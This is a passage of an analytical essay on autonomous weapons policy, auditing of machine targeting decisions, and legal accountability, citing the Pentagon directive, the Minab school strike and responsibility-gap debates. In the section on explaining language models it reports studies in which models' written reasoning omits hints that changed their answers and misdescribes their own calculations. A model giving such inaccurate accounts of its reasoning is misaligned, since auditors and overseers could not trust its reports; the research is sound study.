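Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Before development, the officials check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary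 review. Before fielding, they check the test results, the training, the full legal review and the arrangements for noticing changes in the weapon's data or surroundings.

A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. This partly solves the problem of reviewing a weapon only once. But somebody has to decide what counts as substantial, and a series of small updates could produce a very different weapon without any one of them triggering a review.

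Four groups of weapons do not need this senior approval, although they still need tests and a legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by striking objects such as missiles;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by striking objects;
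- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for instance by jamming them.

The Phalanx fits the second exemption. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for weapons that aren't exempt.

The first exemption depends on what people intend to do with a weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that militaries deploy some weapons as semi-autonomous only as a matter of policy. Its example is the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can find and track targets by itself, although an operator reportedly makes the final decision to attack. Commanders need approval to switch an exempt weapon to autonomous attacks, but if its software already allows such attacks, only that rule prevents them.

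The directive requires designers to leave a weapon's commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over how it uses force, but it does not define the phrase. Just Security notes that in 2016 the United States described this vagueness as deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how people use the weapon. The vagueness is reasonable, since a ship's gun and a drone over a town should not have the same rules, but it gives a reviewer little to measure a weapon against. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one.

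The phrase doesn't mean that a person must approve each attack. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive doesn't require this, and it sets out how officials can approve weapons that attack without further human input. Just Security found no reports that the United States had fielded an offensive weapon of this kind, but it also found no official statement ruling it out.

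### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the new version every year. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* argues that AI can protect troops and make operations precise enough to reduce civilian harm.

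The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable and robust, which includes performing well outside the conditions its designers intended. Taken literally, no number of successful trials on a range can show that a system meets that standard. The memorandum also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard test methods for review, and called for plans for an AI test range, if Congress funds it.

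A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that if an accident happened on an ally's territory, the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights there. An enemy would then have a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. He doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse these risks, and asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff working specifically on civilian harm. The following week he told NOTUS that he had received no reply.

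Gallego was objecting to a text that did not yet exist, and the memorandum did not order the Pentagon to weaken its tests. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. Commanders have a strong interest in weapons that work and don't hit their own troops, but a weapon that does both can still endanger civilians.

It also matters who checks the tests. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and Horowitz write that the memorandum leaves accountability for military AI with the chain of command rather than outside regulators. The Pentagon's office of the director of operational test and evaluation sets standards for realistic tests and judges whether weapons under its oversight have met them. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate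 Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Liang also describes a draft defence bill, approved by a Senate committee in June, that would write the senior review and testing criteria into law and create a register of failures and near misses. It was uncertain whether Congress would pass the bill.

The Pentagon's deadline was 3 September, but it had apparently not published an update by early December. Vincent's 2 December report on the Pentagon's plans for autonomous warfare does not mention one. The 2023 directive therefore appears to be the latest public version. The Pentagon may have completed a revision without releasing it, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has relaxed the safeguards that Gallego wanted to protect.

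### Delay as a risk

The Pentagon has published faster procedures for weapons that defend against drones. In a memorandum dated 28 September 2026, Hegseth told reviewers to treat delay as an operational risk. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to the department's release, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. ExecutiveGov reports that officials will issue interim or conditional approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk, so that crews can use a system while others finish the paperwork.

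The memorandum covers counter-drone equipment in general, much of which is not autonomous, and does not change the rules for using it in operations. Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

Delaying a weapon for more testing can kill people. Suppose drone attacks kill two soldiers a month at a base, and a new autonomous gun would prevent half of those deaths. During six more months of tests, six soldiers would die whom the gun would have saved. If the tests were unlikely to reveal anything new, the delay would be hard to defend. But a fair comparison also needs an estimate of how many people the gun would kill by mistake, for instance by firing at a civilian aircraft, and without tests there is little to base that estimate on.

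Ten days may be enough for a lawyer to read a good test report on a familiar kind of gun, but not to run thousands of missing trials. The period starts only once the lawyer has the necessary information, so the greater danger is that officials will accept a thin report as sufficient. A reviewer who refuses a request must send written reasons to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. A corrected version of the memorandum, dated 5 November, tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that this version also dropped a line about coordinating a fielding review with a deputy general counsel. These rules make it harder to block a useful weapon through inertia, but they also put pressure on a reviewer who has good reason to ask for more tests.

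The case for fielding a weapon quickly is strongest for weapons that shoot at drones near a base, where the threat is immediate and few of the targets carry people. It is much weaker for the munition on the supply road. The army can send piloted drones instead while testers finish, and if the munition has a flaw, the people it kills may be civilians who gained nothing from its early use.

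## Auditing a machine's decision after an attack

Testing and legal review will miss some failures, which armies will discover only when an attack goes wrong. Someone other than the user then has to audit the attack to establish what happened, why the system acted as it did, and whether it was right. Each question requires different evidence, so even a full answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

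Suppose the loitering munition on the supply road destroys a white van with ladders on its roof. A recording may show the van, the time and the score of 0.91 that triggered the dive. It will not show whether the ladders raised the score, or whether the driver was a decorator or a soldier moving ammunition. If he was a soldier, the strike may have been lawful even if the software matched the van for a bad reason, such as the ladders' resemblance to a rocket launcher. An auditor who checked only the result would count the strike as a success and miss the fault, which could later lead the weapon to attack a decorator's van.

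### The evidence and how it disappears

| Question | Evidence an auditor needs | What destroys or hides it |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Sensor recordings, flight path, time and place of impact, remains at the site | The munition explodes, jamming cuts the link, the enemy holds the site |
| Why did the system do it? | Exact software version, target profile, threshold, sensor input, orders | Updates overwrite the old version, and armies and suppliers keep the rest secret |
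| Was it right? | Who the victims were and what they were doing, what the commander knew, the harm and advantage expected | Witnesses flee, families bury the dead, staff keep no note of their estimates |

A loitering munition destroys itself when it strikes, along with any data it has not sent back, whereas an airliner's flight recorder survives most crashes. Armies want autonomous weapons partly because they can keep working when the enemy jams radio links, so the attacks that no person watched will often leave the least data. If the enemy holds the site of the attack, it controls the wreckage and access to witnesses, and it may have reasons to mislead investigators about both.

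Even a record of the installed software version may not be enough. Wood and Rebera point out that if a system can rewrite its own program while operating, nobody can be sure afterwards what code was running. An army that wants to audit its weapons can refuse to buy ones with that feature.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists several reasons decision-support systems can be opaque. Some are technical. A system may leave no readable evidence of its reasoning, or its sensors, classifiers and interfaces may interact in ways that are hard to trace. Others are missing information about the data, official or commercial secrecy, and poor documentation. The same obstacles apply to autonomous weapons, and better record-keeping alone would remove some of them.

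In the United States, less of this information is now public. The Pentagon has stopped issuing public reports on weapons testing, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026), so outsiders will find it harder to check whether a failure in combat had already appeared in tests. The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the only public version dates from 2018. The Army has also not published its report of nearly 400 pages on an Iranian drone strike that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. The copy described in CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* was heavily redacted.

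### Explaining an image classifier

Explanation methods try to identify what caused a model's output. For an image classifier, one of the simplest is occlusion:

1. The auditor runs the saved picture of the van through the same version of the classifier and notes the score, 0.91.
2. The auditor covers a small patch of the picture with a grey square, runs the classifier again and notes the new score.
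3. The auditor repeats this until the square has covered every part of the picture.
4. A program colours each patch according to how far the score fell, which produces a heat map.

If *f*(*x*) is the score for picture *x*, the importance of a region *r* is:

importance(*r*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *r* covered)

If covering the ladders with the square lowers the score from 0.91 to 0.30, and covering the windscreen lowers it only to 0.90, the ladders have an importance of 0.61 and the windscreen 0.01. Other, much faster methods calculate how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker.

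Such a map can miss a cause. Suppose either the ladders or a dark tarpaulin would have been enough for a match. Covering only one leaves the other visible, so both get an importance near zero even though they produced the match. The score may also fall simply because a grey square looks unlike anything on a real van.

Researchers have tested whether heat maps reflect what a classifier learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained classifier's learned values with random numbers, which should have completely changed any faithful map. Some methods passed this test, but others kept producing nearly the same convincing outlines of the object. Auditors usually do not know in advance which misleading cue a classifier may have learned. In 2022 Adebayo and others planted such cues in training pictures and found that explanation methods were of little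 help to people who did not already know which cue to look for.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim studied methods, including several popular ones, whose importance scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on some baseline input, such as a black picture. They proved that, for reasonably complex models, these methods can do no better than random guessing at telling whether a small change to a feature would alter the output. They also found that, once the auditor has a concrete question, rerunning the model on altered inputs can work better than many of the elaborate methods. An auditor who suspects the ladders can photograph similar vans with and without them, in different light, and count the matches.

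Even a perfect heat map explains only the classifier's output. It cannot show why engineers left ladders out of the training data, or why a commander sent the munition down a road that decorators use.

### Explaining a language model

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, calculating each from the text so far. If an officer asks why it recommended a target, it produces the explanation in the same way, working from the earlier text, including its own recommendation. It has at best limited access to the calculations behind that recommendation, so the explanation may be a sensible justification unrelated to what caused the recommendation.

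Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is better evidence because the reasoning can influence the answer. Anthropic researchers tested this reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the model's reasoning should have mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left the hint out, so an auditor should not assume that a thorough explanation is faithful.

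Newer models may do better, and the test may have made written reasoning look less reliable than it usually is, because a model can follow a hint without working anything out. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models have much more trouble hiding what they are doing when a task is too hard to complete without writing down the steps. A recommendation might require written steps if it combines ten intelligence reports, but it would not if it only repeats a label from a database.

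Researchers can also change a model's internal values to test what caused its recommendation. They might run the model on two versions of a file, one describing a building as a barracks and the other as a school, then copy some of the values from one run into the other. If the recommendation changes, those values helped cause it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers used related techniques to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described the standard method of carrying the one. Even with full access to the model, the researchers got a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

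### Whether people explain themselves any better

An officer can appear before an inquiry and give reasons for an attack. *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?*, an opinion article in Responsible Statecraft, argues that the laws of war depend on this because they assume someone can state the facts that made a target seem legitimate.

But people are often wrong about why they decided something. In an experiment reported by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave its position as a reason. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked 120 people to choose the more attractive of two faces, and sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. They noticed at most about a quarter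 of the swaps. Many explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by praising a feature that only the rejected face had. Careful questioning can help. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013 but first guided participants through recalling how they had chosen, and those participants detected about 80% of the swaps.

An officer's sincere account of a strike can be as mistaken as a language model's, and an officer who fears punishment may also lie. For many legal purposes, however, an inquiry only needs to establish what information the officer had and whether acting on it was reasonable. It can do so using messages, maps and other witnesses, without finding out what ultimately caused the decision.

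An auditor who has a frozen copy of the weapon's software and its original input can rerun the decision 10,000 times, changing one detail each time, which is impossible with a human officer's decision.

### The Patriot shootdowns

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. Britain's Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry in 2004.

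The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The board found that the criteria for this class were too broad because they covered missiles worldwide rather than the ones Iraq was likely to have. The battery signaled the aircraft to identify itself as friendly and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had failed without its crew knowing. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic because some of the battery's communications equipment was missing.

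In April another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. American investigators found that the system had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In 2005 a Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, published a summary of wider problems, including unreliable identification of friendly aircraft and crews trained to trust the software.

These inquiries had good evidence. The launchers and their crews survived on ground that friendly forces held, and the victims' identities were known. The system also classified targets by written rules, so engineers could read them and see how a Tornado satisfied them. A neural network contains no such rules. The victims' own governments also wanted answers, which is less likely when the dead are enemy civilians.

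### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In 2021, a UN panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported that drones and autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish attack drone, had hunted down and "remotely engaged" retreating forces. It added that the weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. The panel's remarks on the Kargu-2 take up only a few lines of a very long report.

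"Remotely engaged" suggests that a person was in control, but the remark about connectivity describes something the weapons could do without one. The passage does not identify a particular attack, a victim or any drone's operating mode. STM, the manufacturer, later said that an operator has to approve an attack.

Wreckage would not show whether a person or the drone chose the target, because a drone that can work in either mode leaves the same fragments in both. An auditor would need the memory of a drone that had not exploded, its control station's records, or testimony from the people who launched it. None of these is public, and five years later Human Rights Watch still says only that the drone was "reportedly" used. The case is therefore poor evidence on whether a machine has ever chosen to kill someone.

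### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the compound of the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which retells a Bloomberg investigation. Other counts go as high as about 180. People had chosen the target in advance, so any part AI played was in decision support, and the attack was not one by an autonomous weapon.

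Outsiders have established much of what happened. A resident told Amnesty International (2026) that at around 10 a.m. staff had begun asking parents to collect their children, and the provincial governor put the strike at 10.45. Satellite pictures analysed by the Washington Post show that the site gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and a play area appears on Google Earth by 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A UN fact-finding mission found that the school building was the missiles' intended point of impact, as Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports.

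Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from officials who spoke anonymously. They told Bloomberg that the main targeting database still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. An analyst had recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to that database. Staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. Some personnel expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, but it did not. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site. Earlier cuts had reduced Central Command's team of these specialists from ten people to one.

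The New York Times reported in June that targeting staff had used a seven-year-old satellite picture that did not show the school. Such a picture would date from about 2019, but commercial pictures from 2018 already showed a football pitch and play markings. Investigators could resolve this apparent discrepancy by releasing the picture.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior American officials have said the campaign relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. The claim that this particular school passed through Maven rests on the anonymous accounts. The role of Anthropic's Claude, which worked with Maven, is even less clear. The Decoder cites reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) wrote that it helps to identify points of interest and does not directly create targets.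 Nobody has published evidence that Claude proposed the school, or that any AI model examined a picture of it and classified it as military.

In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that its sources blamed people and old information. Officials quoted by Bloomberg put more weight on overreliance on AI. Both can be true, since an old label may have caused the error while confidence in the software stopped people from checking it. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* also reported that there is no evidence Maven malfunctioned, but software can recommend a school even when it works as designed.

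An auditor with access could test how much Maven mattered. They could run the version used in February on the same files, with and without the analyst's note, to see whether the note would have removed the school from the list. They could also give the same files and the same number of hours to staff working without Maven. The first test requires a saved copy of the old version, because Palantir has reportedly since changed the software to look again for signs that would disqualify a target.

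The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission said the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site, had not adequately verified it, and had acted recklessly. The US government rejects the findings.

The Pentagon began its own investigation in March, and the head of Central Command said on 19 May that it was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). By October the investigation had been nearly complete for months, but advisers to Hegseth planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.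 The report had apparently not appeared by early December. A draft House bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it, but the Pentagon says the investigation is still going on, so that period might not begin for some time.

Responsible Statecraft argues that AI makes the basis of a targeting decision unknowable by design. That may be true of a neural network's match, but the most important evidence found so far about Minab is an analyst's note, a database entry and some satellite images. Ordinary investigators can understand these without any method for explaining AI decisions, as long as they are given access.

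### Recorders, replays and outside auditors

A protected recorder for an autonomous weapon would have to store its data outside the warhead. The munition could transmit a short record before impact, with the software version, the target profile, the score and one picture. If the record is 50 kilobytes and the link carries 100 kilobits per second, sending it takes four seconds, slightly less than the five-second dive in the school-bus example. Under jamming, a second drone that stays behind could store the record, or the army could forbid attacks that leave no record and give up some military advantage. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, would reveal later tampering if somebody outside the unit held a copy of the code. The record would show what the weapon sensed and how it scored the target, but not who the man in the van was.

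Auditors could also show 20 officers a recording of the scene, mixed with recordings of other vehicles, and ask whether they would attack in each case. Not telling the officers which attacks went wrong limits the hindsight that distorts most inquiries. If 18 of the 20 would have held fire, the weapon probably failed the commander's standard. If all 20 would have attacked, people would have made the same mistake from that recording, though a pilot might have circled for a second look. Replays are better for judging identification than proportionality, on which officers disagree widely even when they have the same facts.

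Neither method helps much if the army investigates itself and keeps the findings secret. Responsible Statecraft proposes compulsory disclosure of how the algorithm worked, and independent investigators with binding rights of access, modelled on the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization. Under those rules, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, which encourages witnesses to be frank. But the rules cover civil aircraft, which every country wants to make safer, whereas an army at war has reasons to hide its weapons' flaws from the enemy. Inspectors with security clearance who report to a parliament could see the secret records, but the public could not check much of their work. The UN mission on Iran, by contrast, could publish its judgement of the strike but had no access to Maven's files.

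Auditors should also choose some attacks at random, including ones the army recorded as successes, because a unit that does not know it hit the wrong vehicle will not report the mistake. By the rule of three, 300 randomly chosen attacks without a wrongful target would put the rate of wrongful targets below about 1%. But the auditors would have to establish what each attack hit, which they often could not do on enemy-held ground. Dropping those attacks from the sample would leave out the places where mistakes are hardest to notice.

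## Who answers for a wrongful killing

Even if an audit establishes exactly why the loitering munition dived on a decorator's van, his family may find that nobody has to answer for his death. Someone who is accountable for an act must explain it and bear legal or other consequences. Causing a death is not enough to make someone accountable for it. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) separates causation, a matter of fact, from attribution, a judgement about who ought to bear legal responsibility. The engineer who trained the classifier, the officer who chose the road and the sergeant who launched the munition all helped to cause the decorator's death. Whether any of them deserves blame depends on what they knew, what they intended and what they could have done differently.

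Philosophers speak of a *responsibility gap* when somebody ought to be held responsible for a harm but nobody fairly can be. Some think that autonomous weapons create such gaps and that it is therefore wrong for armies to use them.

### The argument step by step

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem in a 2004 article about learning machines in general. People normally hold a machine's operator responsible for what it does, because the operator knows how it will behave and can control it. Matthias argued that if a machine changes its own behaviour through experience, neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control it, so blaming them is unfair.

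Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has made no mistake. It knows that they are surrendering and kills them for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

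1. An army may use a weapon only if people can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. They cannot justly blame the programmers, who built the weapon to make its own choices and may have warned that some would be bad.
3. They cannot justly blame the commander, because the more the weapon decides for itself, the less the commander's orders determine what it does.
4. They cannot justly blame the weapon, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
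5. An army may therefore not use the weapon.

Sparrow defends the first premise partly as a matter of respect. He writes that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He also argues, on practical grounds, that if nobody can identify the people responsible for war crimes, nobody can prosecute them, and armies will probably fight more brutally.

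The aircraft in Sparrow's example acts on something like its own beliefs and values. He thought fire-and-forget weapons raised no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. A munition that compares vehicles with a fixed profile is much more like a fire-and-forget missile than like his aircraft, so his original argument does not cover most autonomous weapons that exist today. A weaker version may still cover them. A classifier has no values of its own, but it can make errors that nobody foresaw, and blaming people for what they could not foresee also seems unfair.

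### Whether there must always be someone to blame

Accidents are unavoidable in war, and Sparrow accepts that sometimes no one can be held responsible. He objects to weapons whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible, and he includes anti-personnel mines among them. The philosopher Vincent Müller goes further and argues that a principle allowing no gaps in responsibility would be unworkable.

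So the first premise depends on how common the gaps are, which depends on what one counts. Suppose the munition wrongly hits six vehicles in 1,000 attacks, and investigators can trace four of the six to somebody's carelessness. Nobody is to blame for the other two. Those two are 0.2% of all attacks, which may seem like the ordinary misfortune of war, but they are a third of the wrongful ones. Sparrow says that the principle matters most for civilian deaths, which favours measuring the gaps as a share of wrongful attacks.

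Even then, the objection, like the dignity argument, does not seem to outweigh any lives the weapon saves. The victims' families would still be owed an explanation and compensation, but an army could provide both without finding a culprit.

### Programmers, commanders and machines

One reply to the second and third premises is that too many people are responsible, rather than too few. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener calls this "abundance". An engineer left ladders out of the training data, an official bought the munition without asking about vans, and an officer sent it down a road that tradesmen use. All three bear some responsibility for the decorator's death. This is a good answer to Sparrow's claim that nobody is responsible, but it may not help the family much, because three people who were each slightly careless may each deserve a reprimand without any deserving a conviction for killing.

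Another reply compares the commander to an artillery officer, who knows that some shells fall short, fires anyway and accepts responsibility for the risk. A commander who knows that the munition wrongly hits six vehicles per 1,000 attacks is in much the same position. The comparison holds only if the commander has an accurate error rate for conditions like those on the road. If the manufacturer supplied a false rate, much of the blame moves to the manufacturer. If nobody measured the rate, the commander chose to launch without knowing it.

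In *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (2024), Leah West, a law professor and former Canadian army officer, lists what the commander should find out first. The list includes how many people or objects of doubtful status are in the area, how well the system distinguishes lawful targets from others, how often its data are updated, and how far it is set to hold fire when a target is ambiguous. A commander who never asked has little basis for claiming that the weapon was unpredictable. The third premise therefore holds only for errors that reasonable enquiries would not have revealed.

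Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that there are no responsibility gaps. If a harm is blameless, nobody ought to be held responsible for it. Otherwise, the blame falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. They think the real problem is a *control gap*, which exists when a machine does not keep its risks at a morally acceptable level. This is persuasive, and it moves attention from finding a culprit after a death to preventing the death. But it requires somebody to specify what level of risk is acceptable, and the Pentagon's directive, for example, does not.

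The fourth premise is the most secure. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, argues that punishing a sufficiently sophisticated robot could one day make sense, but no current weapon qualifies. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, writes about AI agents that run scientific computers, but his point also applies to weapons. Engineers can retrain a system or switch it off, but it has no career or liberty to lose, so the threat of punishment cannot restrain it when it acts. He adds that giving it a strong interest in its own survival might only teach it to hide its faults.

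### What a criminal court would have to prove

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for war crimes under a treaty called the Rome Statute. Article 30 normally requires prosecutors to prove both intent and knowledge. People intend a result if they mean to cause it, or if they are aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have read those words as requiring near certainty.

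*Recklessness* means consciously taking an unjustified risk. It does not normally satisfy Article 30, but it is sometimes enough under customary international law. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for attacks on civilians. *Negligence* means failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. A soldier who was merely negligent has not committed the war crime of attacking civilians, even if many people died.

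An autonomous weapon could therefore do terrible harm without anyone having committed a crime. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) gives the examples of a weapon that sinks a cruise ship, destroys a village or shoots down a passenger jet although nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. Some lawyers compare such a weapon to a rifle and others to a soldier who has gone rogue, but the paper concludes that under either comparison nobody is directly liable unless a person acted wilfully.

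Article 28 appears to offer a way round this problem. It makes military commanders liable for crimes by forces under their effective command and control if they knew or *should have known* about the crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is much easier to prove than intent.

But the commander's liability depends on a crime by a subordinate, and a munition cannot commit one because it has no intent. An officer also cannot discipline a munition or send it for trial, as the article requires commanders to do with soldiers. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) says that command responsibility does not work for these weapons, then recommends it for commanders who deploy one with foreseeable defects. The recommendation would work if a human subordinate had committed a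 crime with the weapon. Otherwise the prosecutor would have to charge the commander over the decision to deploy it, and Article 30 would apply again.

West is too quick to conclude that existing law is sufficient. West thinks a commander who did not take appropriate care is directly or indirectly liable if a war crime follows, but carelessness alone does not turn a mistaken attack into a war crime. Such carelessness may still be an offence under a country's own military law. An American court martial, for example, can convict an officer of dereliction of duty through neglect. The penalty is usually much lighter than for a war crime, and the officer's own army decides whether to bring the charge.

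### Heller's comparison with soldiers

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) made the lack of accountability a central argument against autonomous weapons. Kevin Jon Heller, the law professor who defends them because soldiers make such poor decisions, replies that critics have not compared the weapons' errors with soldiers' errors. Heller (2023) accepts that some errors by autonomous weapons will leave nobody to convict. But a soldier who destroys an ambulance because he honestly believes it is a tank has not committed a war crime either, even if his belief was grossly negligent. Heller argues that accountability gives no reason to ban the weapons unless they make such errors more often than soldiers do.

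The accountability gap for human mistakes is large. Heller cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken the hospital for a Taliban-held building a few hundred metres away. The army disciplined about 16 people and prosecuted none. The general who released the findings said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional.

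Heller also answers the "many hands" objection, which is that so many people build, buy and operate an autonomous weapon that investigators cannot find the guilty one. He replies that one guilty person is enough. In his example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know about this weakness, but the programmer did, so Heller argues that a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. That conviction is doubtful, because aiding a crime normally requires that somebody else committed one, and the officer was innocent. The ICC also requires the person aiding a crime to act for the purpose of facilitating it, and this programmer may only have wanted to meet a deadline.

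Heller's argument about commanders is stronger. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in Naser Orić's case that prosecutors need not name the subordinates who committed a crime if they can show that the perpetrators belonged to a unit under the commander's control. Heller concludes that command responsibility leaves a gap unique to autonomous weapons only if a human is guilty, nobody can identify that person, and the person's group is outside every military or civilian chain of command. Cases that meet all three conditions must be rare.

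Oddly, however, machines could fail Heller's main test by reducing accountability even as they reduce wrongful deaths. Suppose (the figures are invented) that soldiers wrongly kill ten people in 1,000 missions, three deliberately and seven by mistake. Machines on the same missions wrongly kill eight, all through unforeseeable errors. Two fewer people die, but the machines fail the test because the number of deaths for which nobody can be convicted rises from seven to eight. Heller cares most about how many people die, so he would presumably choose the machines, and that choice would be hard to fault.

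In a reply in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, Marta Bo rejects the idea that the present lack of accountability for mistakes in war excuses a further lack when AI is used. She agrees that few people answer for such mistakes, but denies that this is inevitable. She blames it partly on laws aimed mainly at intended harm, and partly on governments that lack the will to deal with unintended harm. She quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan on how people in a targeting team excuse themselves. The analyst feels that the commander pushed for a low casualty estimate, the commander trusted the estimate, and everyone can call the result a mistake. Bo expects AI to add more layers that people can use to excuse themselves.

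Heller's (2025) rejoinder, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, takes up five topics, none of them accountability. He does say that a state that wants to use a weapon always bears the burden of showing that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would. He also asks why it should matter to a dead civilian whether the error that killed them was predictable.

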